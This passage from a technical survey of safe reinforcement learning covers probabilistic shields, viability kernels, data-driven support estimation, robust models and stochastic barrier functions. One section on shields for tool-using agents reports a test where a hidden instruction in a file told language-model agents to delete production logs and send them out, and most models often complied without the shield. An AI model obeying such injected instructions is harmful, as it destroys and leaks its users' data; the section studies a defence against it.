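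Saturated shields exist for every MDP and threshold. The general proof is not constructive, since it relies on the axiom of choice, but a program can build shields that approach a saturated one. It starts with only the safest actions and goes through a log of situations and choices. It adds each choice to the shield if the most dangerous policy the enlarged shield would allow still meets the threshold. The resulting shield can depend on the order of the log. If the log at the fork begins with a jump on the left, the program accepts it and then has to reject the jump on the right.

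The same procedure can run while the agent is working, but the shield must change only between episodes. If it changed within an episode, the shield could immediately approve a jump whether the robot had gone left or right, because both cases would start from the same empty record. It would then allow policy C again. The online version therefore blocks a risky choice the first time it comes up and can allow it only from the next episode on.

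### What the new shields let through

Heck and colleagues compared the shields on the slippery grid, two drone-delivery tasks and a power-management task in which a device should serve as many requests as possible before its battery runs out. The table gives the results for agents trained on reward alone, with a threshold of 20%. Each cell gives the risk of failure, then the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. The offline shield was built from a log of a million steps.

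| Task | Risk without a shield | Classical | Additive δ | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery grid | 12.5% | 0%, 2% | 12.5%, 74% | 12.5%, 94% | 12.5%, 97% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, 100% | 6.2%, 87% | 9.7%, 91% |
| Small drone task | 24.0% | 0%, 21% | 24.0%, 100% | 16.0%, 54% | 20.0%, 66% |
| Large drone task | 91.2% | 0%, 16% | 13.9%, 92% | 19.7%, 73% | 20.0%, 74% |

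The additive δ-shield exceeded the threshold in two tasks, where it blocked no choices. On the large drone task it stayed within the threshold and allowed more choices than any of the safe shields, but nothing guaranteed in advance that it would stay within the threshold. The online and offline shields met the threshold in every task, as the theory requires, and allowed far more choices than the classical shield.

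The optimistic shield let the large drone fail 59% of the time. The pessimistic shield, despite its more flexible definition, allowed no more choices than the classical one in these tests. Its assumption about the other branches seems too severe for it to be of much use.

The results also show the effect of losing the second guarantee. The agent on the slippery grid had a risk of 12.5%, which already met the threshold, yet the offline shield altered about 3% of its choices. A cautious agent on the small drone task had a risk of 1.4%, and the offline shield still altered about 15% of its choices. The additive shield altered none of this agent's choices.

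Heck and colleagues estimated the risks for the online and optimistic shields from simulated episodes of 50 steps, which can miss later failures. On the power-management task, where the optimistic shield passed every choice, the simulations gave a risk of 16.5% for an agent whose calculated risk is 47.9%. The proof that the online shield is safe does not depend on these simulations. The share of choices passed is only a proxy for how well the shielded agent does its job, which is what an owner cares about.

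The constructed shields are practical for models of this size. They handled at least 700 queries per second, used less than 500 megabytes of memory, and in most cases came close to their final permissiveness after 40,000 steps. They learn slowly from an agent that rarely repeats itself. For an agent acting at random on the small drone task, the offline shield allowed 72% of choices, no more than the classical shield did. A simpler version that uses only the current state, without the history, allowed 81%. For the reward-seeking agent on the same task, however, the simpler version allowed only 24%, compared with 66% for the shield with full memory.

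### Making the agent declare its risks

The fork is a problem because the shield learns about the robot's plans for only one side. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, have the agent state in advance how much risk it wants to reserve for each outcome. They add a number $q$ to the state, the probability of a violation that the agent may still incur from there on. At the start, $q$ equals the threshold. Along with each choice of action, the agent assigns a new level $q'(s')$ to every possible next state $s'$. The shield accepts the choice if it meets two conditions:

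$$\sum_a \pi(a) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, q'(s') \le q \qquad \text{and} \qquad q'(s') \ge \beta(s') \ \text{ for every } s'.$$

Here $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$, and $\beta(s')$ is an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk from $s'$. A program calculates $\beta$ before training. The first condition stops the agent from allocating more risk on average than it is allowed. The second stops it from setting a risk limit that no policy can meet.

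An unsafe state has $\beta = 1$, so the level there must be 1. To prove safety, we follow a run until its first violation, or until step $t$ if there is none by then. The average level at that point is at most the initial threshold, because no step raises the average. Runs that ended in a violation have level 1, and the others have level at least 0. The probability of a violation by step $t$ is therefore at most the threshold, for every $t$.

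Suppose the delivery robot starts with a level of 0.01. The level on Ledge must cover a 0.001 chance of falling, so after a successful crossing the robot returns to Depot with at most

$$q' = \frac{q - 0.001}{0.999}.$$

The level is about 0.0090 after one crossing and 0.00005 after ten. The robot can then cross an eleventh time with a probability of only 4.5%, and after that it must stay in the corridor. Its total risk is exactly 1%, whereas the additive δ-shield would have let it keep crossing until it fell.

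To jump on the left, a robot at the fork has to assign a level of 1 to the left and 0 to the right before the coin falls. Policies A and B can both do this, but C would need a level of 1 on each side, which averages to 1 and exceeds the threshold of 0.5, so the shield can allow A and B and still stop C. This is compatible with the theorem by Heck and colleagues, because the shield now receives information that their definition leaves out. An existing agent that only proposes actions cannot use the shield until someone adds the declarations or trains the agent to make them.

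Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that if $\beta$ is exact, the best policy in the enlarged model is the best of all policies that meet the threshold. If $\beta$ is only close to exact, that policy's reward is close to the best, provided some policy has a risk strictly below the threshold. The agent can use any standard learning algorithm, since the shield changes the states and actions the algorithm works with.

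The method was tested with PPO on a media-streaming task, four grid worlds and a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 states, with thresholds between 0.1% and 5%. The shielded agent stayed within its threshold during and after training in every task. In the grid worlds it reached or nearly reached the highest possible reward. The Lagrangian version of PPO and Constrained Policy Optimization both appeared to learn the constraint, but they earned clearly less reward. Shielding slowed learning somewhat compared with ordinary PPO, most of all in two grids where the direct route ran too close to lava and the agent had to find a detour.

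The method requires the engineer to know the transition probabilities that matter for safety, but not the rewards. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call this a strong assumption. A follow-up, *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026), replaces the exact probabilities with sets of possible ones and makes the declared levels cover the worst member of each set.

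### What a positive threshold gives up

The classical shield can filter actions using only the current state. With a positive threshold, a shield that is both safe and reasonably permissive usually needs a record of the risks already taken. It also needs either a declaration from the agent or a fixed rule for dividing the remaining risk. Without a declaration, the shield has to alter some safe policies, and no single way of dividing the risk is best.

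The guarantee also depends on what counts as one run. Suppose the delivery robot's risk level returns to 0.01 every morning. The shield works as intended each day, but a robot that uses its full allowance daily has a 97% chance of falling within a year. To limit the total risk, the owner would have to set one level for the robot's whole working life. A classical shield can restart every day because a risk of zero does not accumulate.

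Finally, the sizes of the probabilities begin to matter. If the true chance of falling from the ledge is 0.002 instead of 0.001, the ten crossings that the shield approves carry a combined risk of about 2% rather than 1%. The classical shield would have blocked the ledge in either case.

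## Learning from data which successors are possible

A classical shield blocks the ledge whether the risk of falling is 0.001 or 0.002 per crossing, but only if its model lists Fall as a possible successor. An engineer who builds the model from observations may leave Fall out, because at a risk of 0.001 the chance of seeing no falls in 1,000 crossings is $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$. If there are no falls, every recorded crossing ends at Depot, so the estimated successor support is {Depot} and the removal rule wrongly keeps Ledge in the kernel. The shield then allows "short" on every trip, and a robot that always proposes it eventually falls with probability one.

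An engineer who estimates expected cost from the same crossings also gets zero, which is off by only 0.001 falls per crossing. An estimate of the kernel can't be slightly wrong about Ledge, because the kernel either contains that state or doesn't, and the answer changes as soon as the probability of a fall rises above zero.

If the records are accurate, the observed successors are a subset of the real ones. Missing successors make it easier for an action to pass the removal rule, so the computed kernel contains the true kernel, and its only possible errors are extra states wrongly counted as safe. An action that nobody has tried has no observed successors, so the condition $\mathrm{Post}(s,a) \subseteq K$ holds trivially, and a program that doesn't check for this case would allow the action.

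### What a thousand safe crossings establish

Suppose a robot has crossed $n$ times without falling. If the true risk per crossing is $p$, such a record has probability $(1-p)^n$. This drops below 5% once $p$ exceeds

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ trials without a failure, the risk is at most $3/n$ with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 crossings without a fall, the bound is 0.003, three times the real risk. To confirm that the low rail lowers the risk to one in a billion, the owner would need three billion crossings without a fall.

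The bound never reaches zero, and no other analysis of the same record can reduce it to zero. Suppose a fall is impossible on one ledge and has probability $1/(100n)$ on another. On the second ledge, $n$ crossings pass without a fall about 99% of the time. Any test that uses only the outcomes and accepts the first ledge as safe at least 95% of the time must therefore accept the second at least 94% of the time. Yet Ledge belongs to the kernel only in the first case. More crossings make smaller risks detectable, but some risks will always be too small to detect.

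### How many samples reveal the support

Castellano and colleagues get around this by assuming that every possible transition has probability at least $\mu$, a number the engineer knows in advance. In other words, $\mu$ is a lower bound on $p_{\min}$. They also assume a sampler, such as a simulator, that can draw a next state for any state and action on request. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the samples contain every possible outcome if the number drawn for each state and action is at least

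$$N \ \ge\ \frac{1}{\mu}\,\log\frac{2|S|^2|A|}{\delta}.$$

The proof uses a union bound. An outcome with probability at least $\mu$ fails to appear in $N$ samples with probability at most $(1-\mu)^N \le e^{-\mu N}$. There are at most $2|S|^2|A|$ combinations of state, action, next state and damage, where the factor of 2 counts "damage" and "no damage". The chance of missing any combination that has probability at least $\mu$ is therefore at most $2|S|^2|A|\,e^{-\mu N}$, and setting this bound equal to $\delta$ gives the formula.

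The delivery robot has four states and at most two actions in each. With $\delta = 0.05$, the logarithm is 7.15, so $\mu = 0.001$ requires about 7,200 samples per state and action, and $\mu = 10^{-6}$ requires about 7.2 million. On average, the robot falls seven times in 7,200 crossings, so it is better to collect the samples in a simulator. With $\mu = 0.001$, an engineer who already knows that a fall from the ledge is the only outcome in doubt needs about 3,000 crossings, less than half as many.

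The number of samples needed for each state-action pair grows slowly with the size of the model. With a million states and ten actions, $\mu = 0.001$ requires about 33,600 samples per pair, less than five times as many as for the robot, although there are now ten million pairs to sample.

Finding the support can take much less data than estimating probabilities or values. A single fall proves that falling is possible, and the first one comes after 1,000 crossings on average. Estimating the probability of a fall with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 100,000 crossings. Once the support is right, the estimated probabilities can be badly wrong without affecting the result, as Castellano and colleagues prove for their budget recursion.

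They also compare the total number of samples with the number needed to learn a policy whose value is within $\epsilon$ of the best. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the totals are

$$\frac{|S||A|}{\mu} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 1$, the second is a million samples per state and action, while the first, for learning the support, is 1,000 at $\mu = 0.001$. Castellano and colleagues conclude that learning the minimal budget takes very few samples, which is true when dangers are moderately rare. At $\mu = 10^{-6}$ the two totals are equal, and for anything rarer, learning the support takes more samples.

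The value of $\mu$ has to come from outside the data, because the lowest frequency in a record gives no information about outcomes missing from it. If the engineer sets $\mu$ to 0.001 and the true risk of a fall is one in a million, there is a 99.3% chance of seeing no fall in 7,200 crossings, and the shield then opens the ledge. Sometimes the system's design determines $\mu$, as in a simulator that decides each step by rolling one twenty-sided die and so can't produce a probability between zero and 1/20. For a real ledge, the engineer has to judge what $\mu$ should be.

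An engineer who doesn't trust any value of $\mu$ can still use the rule of three. After 7,200 safe crossings, the risk of each further crossing is at most about 0.0004 with 95% confidence, so the risk over a hundred more is at most about 4%. This supports a claim that the risk over a fixed number of crossings is below a threshold, which is weaker than support-based safety.

### Robust models and the choice of support

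In the robust MDPs that Asadi and colleagues study, an adversary picks each transition distribution from a permitted set after seeing the state and the controller's action. Engineers often use the set of all distributions within some distance of an estimate. The kernel depends less on the size of this set than on whether any distribution in it allows a successor that has zero probability under the estimate.

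*Robust optimal policies for Markov decision processes with safety-threshold constraints* (Dimitrova, Fu and Topcu, 2016) assumes that all distributions in the set have the same support, so uncertainty about the probabilities doesn't change the kernel. Its algorithm finds the safe actions by applying the removal rule to states that include a remaining budget. The probabilities matter only in the second stage, when the algorithm looks for the policy with the best worst-case reward among the allowed actions. This approach requires knowing which successors are possible, which the engineer with 1,000 safe crossings doesn't know.

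Dimitrova and colleagues also use their method to enforce a probability threshold. They assign each action its largest possible chance of immediate failure and limit the sum of these values on every run. If each crossing has at most a 0.002 chance of a fall, a limit of 0.01 allows five crossings. The sum is never lower than the true risk, but it can be much higher because the method counts the values on the worst path in full, even if the system is unlikely to take that path.

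Suppose the engineer doesn't fix the support, and instead accepts every distribution over the four states whose $L_1$ distance from the estimate (the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities) is at most $\beta$. For any positive $\beta$, the set for "return" contains a distribution in which some of Depot's probability is assigned to Fall. The set for every other action also contains a distribution that gives Fall positive probability, so the first round of the removal rule discards all the states. More data make $\beta$ smaller, but the kernel stays empty as long as $\beta$ is positive.

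Whether Ledge counts as safe therefore depends on the support the engineer chooses, not on the frequencies. Ledge is safe if the support contains only the successors seen in the 1,000 safe crossings, but nothing is safe if every state is a possible successor. *A Dynamic Game Approach to Distributionally Robust Safety Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (Yang, 2017) describes a related trade-off in control engineering. Methods that use only the support of a disturbance need little information but are often too cautious, while methods that use its full distribution can mislead when the estimate is inaccurate. As a compromise, Yang maximises the probability of staying safe under the worst distribution in a set, such as all those consistent with an estimated support, mean and variance. A controller can use this probability to compare two policies even when neither is certain to be safe.

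Once the engineer has chosen the sets, computing the result is fast. The algorithm of Asadi and colleagues finds the kernel with about $|S|^2$ checks of whether the adversary can force a positive chance of entering a given set in one step. They show how to do each check quickly for several common distance measures.

Deciding whether a target can be reached with probability one requires an extra loop, as in an ordinary MDP, and on the order of $|S|^3$ checks. In each round, an action is kept only if no permitted distribution gives positive probability to a removed state.

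Asadi and colleagues tested the algorithm for targets on slippery grids of up to 6,400 cells and on standard models with up to 10,000 states. With a 60-second limit, it solved 426 of 432 instances. An earlier method, which converts the model into a game and computes a long-run average, solved 81. That method can't handle one of the three distance measures in the test, but on the 288 instances that use the other two, the new algorithm still solved 283. One reason for the gap is that the conversion can make the model exponentially larger. The new algorithm also solves an easier problem, because it determines only whether the probability is one.

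### A shield for tool-using agents, built from logs

Agents based on language models act by calling software tools, and some calls, such as deleting a database, can't be undone. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) builds a shield for such agents from ordinary logs. The engineer picks a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent is in a protected directory, and their values make up the state. The actions are types of tool call, plus a command to halt, which hands control to a human and is always safe.

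For each state and action, the engineer also lists the candidate successors, which are all the states the action might lead to, without probabilities. Including impossible successors only makes the result more cautious, but omitting a possible one breaks the guarantee, however much data the logs contain. The certificates that Wu, Ong and Xue compute from samples of a disturbance also depend on an exact set of possible disturbances.

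The method then estimates the probabilities from the first $n_0$ logged outcomes for each state and action. The engineer has to fix $n_0$ before looking at the logs, because an agent decides what to do partly in response to earlier outcomes, so the number of records is not independent of what they contain. Around each estimate, the method accepts every distribution on the candidate list within an $L_1$ distance of

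$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n_0}\,\ln\frac{(2^k-2)\,R}{\delta}},$$

where $k$ is the number of candidates and $R$ the number of state-action pairs. If a pair has fewer than $n_0$ records, the method accepts every distribution on its list.

Let $\bar V_t(s)$ be the worst possible probability of irreversible harm within $t$ calls from state $s$. It is 1 in unsafe states and 0 after halting. Elsewhere it starts at 0 and follows

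$$\bar V_t(s) = \max_{a}\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{s'} q(s')\,\bar V_{t-1}(s'),$$

where $a$ ranges over the calls that the shield allows and $q$ over the accepted distributions. The inner maximum is easy to compute. It moves up to $\beta/2$ of the probability from the least dangerous candidates to the most dangerous ones. If the bound is too high, the program forbids one call at a time until it meets the limit.

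With confidence $1-\delta$, no agent behind the shield has a higher risk than this bound over a task of the given length. The formula takes the worst allowed call in every state, so a company can replace its language model without recalculating the bound.

The statistical part gives loose bounds on the risk of rare events. Suppose the candidates for "cross" are Depot and Fall, the logs contain 1,000 safe crossings, $R = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. Then $\beta$ is 0.086, and the bound on the risk of one crossing is 4.3%, compared with 0.3% from the rule of three. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 1.8 million safe crossings, compared with 3,000 under the rule of three, because $\beta$ shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. The method therefore relies heavily on the candidate lists, which can rule out harm altogether.

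Baheri and Wei demonstrate this in a simulated file system. They logged 4,000 episodes of a competent scripted agent that never did anything dangerous, and built several shields from the same logs. An adversarial controller then did as much harm as each shield allowed.

| Shield | Certified risk | Risk with an adversary | State-action pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the estimated probabilities as exact | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
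| Forbids pairs with fewer than 10 records | none given | 0.00 | 80.2% |
| Bayesian | 0.00 | 0.00 | 8.3% |
| Baheri and Wei | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.2% |

The shield in the top row repeated the mistake made with the 1,000 safe crossings. The hazards were missing from the logs, so the shield gave them probability zero and certified an agent that was sure to do harm. The engineer's lists included hazards that nobody had observed, so the new shield blocked them.

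The same shield then controlled seven agents, the scripted one and six built on small Qwen2.5 language models. In 30% of episodes, on average, a hidden instruction in a file told the agent to delete production logs and send them out. None of the 1,050 episodes with the shield ended in harm, compared with 0% to 84.7% of episodes without it, depending on the agent. By the rule of three, this bounds the rate of harm with the shield at 2% for each agent and at 0.29% on average. In one setting, the largest model followed the hidden instruction in 31 of 39 attacks without the shield. The shield blocked the deletions, and the model completed its proper task as often as before. One mid-sized model completed 38.7% of its tasks with the shield, up from 3.3%, because a refusal led it to get a confirmation it had skipped.

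These models are far weaker than the agents that companies deploy at the end of 2026. The bound also holds for stronger agents if its assumptions hold, but a stronger agent is more likely to find a tool effect that the engineer left off the list.

Baheri and Wei compared certified risk with true risk in a separate grid world, where they knew the probabilities. One shield had a certified risk of 7.2% and a true worst-case risk of 0.9%, and it forbade about half of the state-action pairs. The true risk was below the certified risk in all 200 further datasets.

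The method also assumes that the chosen facts capture everything about the past that matters. Baheri and Wei check this by testing whether the outcome of a call still depends on the previous state. When they removed confirmation from these facts, the test detected such a dependence for four of the seven pairs with enough data. The test can prove that the assumption is wrong but, as with falls from the ledge, finding nothing doesn't prove that it is right.

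### Neural networks that approximate the kernel

When a system has too many states to list their successors, researchers train neural networks to recognise the kernel, or to choose actions as if it were known. Many proofs for such methods assume deterministic transitions, so each state and action has a single successor, and observing it once leaves no others to miss. The network's error and states that the data don't cover are still problems.

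*Viability of Future Actions* combines a penalty for violations with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices. The entropy is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ in a state with four equally likely actions and $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ in a state with three. Fewer actions are safe next to a cliff, so a safe policy can get only a smaller bonus there and tends to keep away from the edge. The temperature parameter sets the size of the bonus.

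The resulting policy gives every action some probability, so it cannot guarantee safety on every possible run. The paper proves a weaker guarantee for finite deterministic systems, that for any $\delta$ above zero, a large enough penalty keeps the probability of each unsafe action in the kernel at or below $\delta$. If the system keeps returning to the edge of the kernel, even $\delta = 0.001$ eventually leads to failure. The policy that always takes the most likely action is the better one to deploy, because it is exactly safe once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold. That threshold depends on the temperature, and raising the temperature without raising the penalty eventually makes the policy unsafe.

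Experiments on a simulated pendulum and a one-legged hopping robot tested these most-likely-action policies with noise added to the controls, using 100 episodes per setting. Policies trained at higher temperatures withstood stronger noise. The paper gives the success rates only as a heat map, so the trend is clearer than its size. Some hoppers became robust by standing still. There is no proof that the policies withstand any particular amount of noise.

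Zhang and colleagues, whose network gives each state its own multiplier, start from a requirement that is equivalent to support-based safety. Let $F(x)$ be the discounted number of future violations from state $x$. The policy must keep $F(x) \le 0$ from every possible starting state. After each round of policy training, the network learns to match the target

$$\max\{\lambda(x) + \rho F(x),\ 0\},$$

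where $\lambda(x)$ is the current multiplier and $\rho$ the weight of the added penalty. They prove convergence to the best safe policy if the networks are exact and both reward and violations have a convex structure as functions of the policy. Neural policies generally don't meet the second condition.

For the experiments, Zhang and colleagues relaxed the limit from 0 to 0.1 to avoid overcautious policies. This gives up the exact requirement. With their discount factor of 0.99, a policy that violates the constraint with probability 0.001 at every step has

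$$F = \frac{0.001}{1 - 0.99} = 0.1$$

in every state, so it meets the relaxed limit while causing a violation every 1,000 steps on average. Zhang and colleagues present the costs on their eight tasks as learning curves, without violation rates. The trained multipliers do make a sensible map of danger. Around an obstacle, for instance, the region with high values grows as the robot moves faster and needs more room to brake.

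Wang and Zhang's method, which trains one network per round, follows the removal rule most closely. They tested its accuracy on a simulated car that must steer around a circular obstacle, a problem small enough to solve reliably by numerical methods. The network wrongly accepted 0.42% of the states outside the kernel and wrongly rejected 0.62% of those inside. Training took 46 seconds. A competing method that used the car's known dynamics took about 50 minutes and wrongly accepted 0.21%. A small error rate over sampled states may understate the danger, because a controller optimized for reward near the boundary can visit the misjudged states more often than random sampling does.

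The average cost per episode was about 0.4 on the robotics tasks and 0.3 on the driving tasks, against a limit of 10 (0.04 and 0.03 as fractions of the limit), so violations were uncommon but did occur.

Random transitions would cause a more serious problem. In each round, a state stays in the set if the network estimates that at least 10% of the recorded actions led into the previous set without a violation. In a deterministic system, this means that some action is safe, but when outcomes are random, a state can also pass because a risky action sometimes succeeds. Suppose four out of five crossings of the ledge end in a fall. The fifth reaches Depot, so Ledge passes the 10% test in every round. Before the robot acts, a second pair of networks estimates the chance that the action leads into the learned set, which must be at least 99%. "Short" passes because it always leads to Ledge, so the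 robot would walk onto a ledge where it will probably fall. Wang and Zhang's proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes deterministic transitions.

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) does allow for chance, as well as for an adversary who disturbs the system. They call an action kernel-preserving if a classical shield would allow it under every disturbance. Their algorithm learns a task value and a safety value together, and caps the task value at a scaled version of the safety value so that a high reward can't make an unsafe action look attractive. For finite models, they prove that once the learned values are close enough to a safe configuration, learning converges to a policy that takes only kernel-preserving actions and earns the most reward possible under that restriction.

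Rao and colleagues tested a neural version on 11 simulated robot environments with adversarial disturbances, running 1,500 episodes in each. The highest average cost was 0.03 per episode, for a hopping robot. A conventional safety filter had no recorded cost on that robot but earned only about a third of the reward. They acknowledge that neural approximation breaks the strict guarantee of staying in the kernel. Testing can't restore that guarantee, since even 1,500 episodes without a violation would be consistent with a violation rate of one in 500 episodes.

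## Control under continuous and unbounded noise

The position, speed and disturbances of a robot usually vary continuously, so a program cannot list its states and remove them one by one. Control engineers often write down a formula for a safe region and design the controller to satisfy it at every step, instead of training a network to approximate the kernel. When the system is noisy, they can require the formula to hold for every disturbance or only on average. The two requirements look similar, but a published theorem that the second gives the same guarantee as the first is false.

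### Barrier functions

A barrier function $h$ assigns each state a number that is nonnegative in the safe region and negative outside it. Without noise, the controller must choose its input so that

$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge \alpha\, h(x_k),$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. After $k$ steps $h$ is at least $\alpha^k h(x_0)$, which is never negative, so the system never leaves the region. For a slow robot 10 metres from a cliff, $h$ can simply be the distance to the edge. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the robot may approach by at most 1 metre in the first step, 90 centimetres in the second, and so on. With $\alpha = 0$, it may drive right up to the edge at once.

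Every state where $h$ is nonnegative must have an input that meets the condition, which makes the region part of the viability kernel. Distance to the wall alone is not a suitable $h$ for a fast car, because it is positive even when the car can't stop in time. The car 20 metres from a wall at 100 kilometres an hour needs 48 metres to brake. Distance minus braking distance is a suitable $h$, and equals −28 in this state. In practice, a shield, or filter, often uses the condition to replace an unsuitable input with the closest one that satisfies it.

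With a random disturbance $d$, the next state is $F(x,u,d)$, and the condition splits into two versions:

$$\min_{d \in D} h(F(x,u,d)) \ge \alpha\, h(x) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[h(F(x,u,d))\big] \ge \alpha\, h(x).$$

$D$ is the set of possible disturbances. The worst-case version on the left gives support-based safety. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2023) build a learning algorithm on the same idea. They score a trajectory by its lowest value of $h$, and a state by the lowest trajectory score possible from that state under the best controller. The controller pursues reward where the state's score is nonnegative, and elsewhere only tries to limit the violation.

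The average version on the right lets good outcomes make up for bad ones.

### A walker who is safe on average

Suppose a walker stands on one of the positions 0 to 10, and position 0 is unsafe. From positions 1 to 9, it moves up or down one place with equal probability. From position 10, it stays or moves down one place with equal probability. Let $h(x) = x - 1$, which is nonnegative at the safe positions and −1 at position 0.

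The average condition holds with $\alpha = 0.9$ at every safe position. At positions 1 to 9, the steps up and down cancel, so the average of $h$ after one step equals its current value. At position 10, $h$ is 9 and its average after one step is 8.5, which exceeds $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$.

Yet the walker reaches position 0 with probability one. The removal rule discards position 1 in its first round, position 2 in its second, and so on until no positions are left, and an empty kernel in a finite model makes failure certain. The average time to failure from position $x$ is $x(21 - x)$ steps, or 80 steps from position 5. The worst-case condition does not hold at position 1 for any $\alpha$, because a step down from there takes $h$ from 0 to −1.

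### A theorem that Brownian motion refutes

*Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Clark 2020; *Automatica*, 2021) covers systems that move in continuous time under Gaussian noise. For these systems, the average condition sets a lower bound on the drift of $h$, which is its average rate of change. According to the paper's third theorem, the system stays in the safe region forever with probability one if the controller keeps the drift at or above $-h$.

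Nishimura and Hoshino (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability*, noticed that this contradicts another published result. In their example, the controller cancels any push towards the boundary. This is enough when there is no noise, but a noisy system on the boundary then moves purely at random and can immediately leave the safe set.

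*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refutes the theorem with plain Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose displacement after time $t$ is Gaussian with mean zero and variance $t$. Let $h(x) = x$, so the safe region is $x \ge 0$. The drift is zero, which is at least $-x$ wherever $x$ is positive, so the theorem's condition holds. But a path that starts at 1 has a 32% chance of going below zero by time 1 and a 92% chance by time 100. It eventually goes below zero with probability one, as the walker does.

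The error is in an induction over time intervals. Clark picks a level of $h$, records the times at which the path crosses it in alternating directions, and proves a bound on each interval between crossings in turn. This covers all times only if the crossing times go to infinity. But once Brownian motion reaches a level, it crosses that level infinitely often within any length of time, however short. The crossing times therefore all coincide, and even infinitely many steps of the induction do not get past that moment.

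Clark co-authored the refutation and agreed in a published reply that the theorem is incorrect (*Author's Reply to 'Comment(s) on "Control barrier functions for stochastic systems"'*, 2025). By then other researchers had relied on the theorem, including in five papers that So and colleagues list as using its guarantee.

The original paper also had a theorem about reciprocal barriers, functions such as $B = 1/h$ that grow to infinity at the boundary. Its proof used the same induction, but its conclusion survives. So and colleagues prove it by another route, and Clark's reply contains a corrected proof too. Translating the condition on $B$ back into one on $h$ gives the repair. If $\mu$ is the drift of $h$ and $\sigma$ the strength of its noise, the controller must ensure that

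$$\mu \ \ge\ \frac{\sigma^2}{h} - h^2 a(h),$$

where $a$ is an increasing function with $a(0) = 0$. Near the boundary the last term vanishes, so the drift away from the boundary has to be at least about $\sigma^2/h$. With $\sigma = 1$, that is about 10 at $h = 0.1$ and about 1,000 at $h = 0.001$.

A drift away from the boundary may not keep the system from reaching it, even if the drift grows without limit as the system gets closer. In an analysis by So and colleagues, the drift is $c\,\sigma^2/h^p$. If $p$ is below 1, as with a drift of $1/\sqrt{h}$, and the noise does not fade out, the system has a positive chance of reaching the boundary, however large $c$ is. The system never reaches the boundary if $p$ is above 1, or if $p = 1$ and $c$ is at least one half. The repaired condition has the right power of $h$ but requires $c$ to be about 1, twice what is necessary.

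Nishimura and Hoshino conclude that certainty of safety in continuous time generally requires either unlimited force, which no motor can deliver, or noise that vanishes at the boundary. A digital controller also acts only at intervals, so it cannot counter the noise between actions.

### What the average condition guarantees

The average condition still limits the chance of a violation within a fixed number of steps. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues, 2023) derives such limits for discrete time, building on Harold Kushner's work from the 1960s. The main tool is Ville's inequality. If a random quantity $W_k$ is never negative, and its expected next value given the past is never above its current value, then the chance that $W_k$ ever exceeds a level $\lambda$ is at most $W_0/\lambda$. For example, a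 gambler who starts with 1 euro, plays only fair games and cannot borrow has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever holding more than 10 euros.

Suppose $h$ is never larger than $B$, and let $K$ be the number of steps. Define

$$W_k = \alpha^{-K} B - \alpha^{-k} h(x_k).$$

This is never negative for $k \le K$, because $h(x_k) \le B$ and $\alpha^{-k} \le \alpha^{-K}$. By the average condition,

$$\mathbb{E}[W_{k+1} \mid \text{past}] \ \le\ \alpha^{-K}B - \alpha^{-(k+1)}\,\alpha\, h(x_k) \ =\ W_k,$$

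so Ville's inequality applies. If $h$ becomes negative at some step, $W_k$ exceeds $\alpha^{-K}B$ at that step. The probability of a violation within $K$ steps is therefore at most

$$\frac{W_0}{\alpha^{-K}B} \ =\ 1 - \alpha^K\,\frac{h(x_0)}{B}.$$

The proof can stop the clock at the first violation, so the condition has to hold only in the safe region.

For the walker at position 5, $h(x_0) = 4$ and $B = 9$. The table compares the bound with the true probability of reaching position 0. The value $17/18$ is the largest $\alpha$ for which $h(x) = x - 1$ meets the condition.

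| Steps | True probability | $h = x-1$, $\alpha = 0.9$ | $h = x-1$, $\alpha = 17/18$ | $h = \sin(\pi x/21)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 85% | 75% | 39% |
| 20 | 26% | 95% | 86% | 46% |
| 100 | 72% | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 78% |

With $h = x - 1$, the bound is correct but nearly useless. It gives 56% even for zero steps, because it starts from the ratio $h(x_0)/B$. The sine function gives a much better bound over 100 steps because its average shrinks by the same factor, about 0.989, from every position, so no single position lowers the $\alpha$ used for all the others. The sine function is zero rather than negative at position 0, which the proof also allows. Jang and colleagues use this function as $\phi$ to compare starting states.

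Finding a good $h$ for a real robot is much harder. On a chain of eleven positions, a bound is unnecessary because dynamic programming gives the exact violation probability. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) explains that the barrier gives an upper bound on this probability. Engineers accept the looser figure when the exact computation becomes too large.

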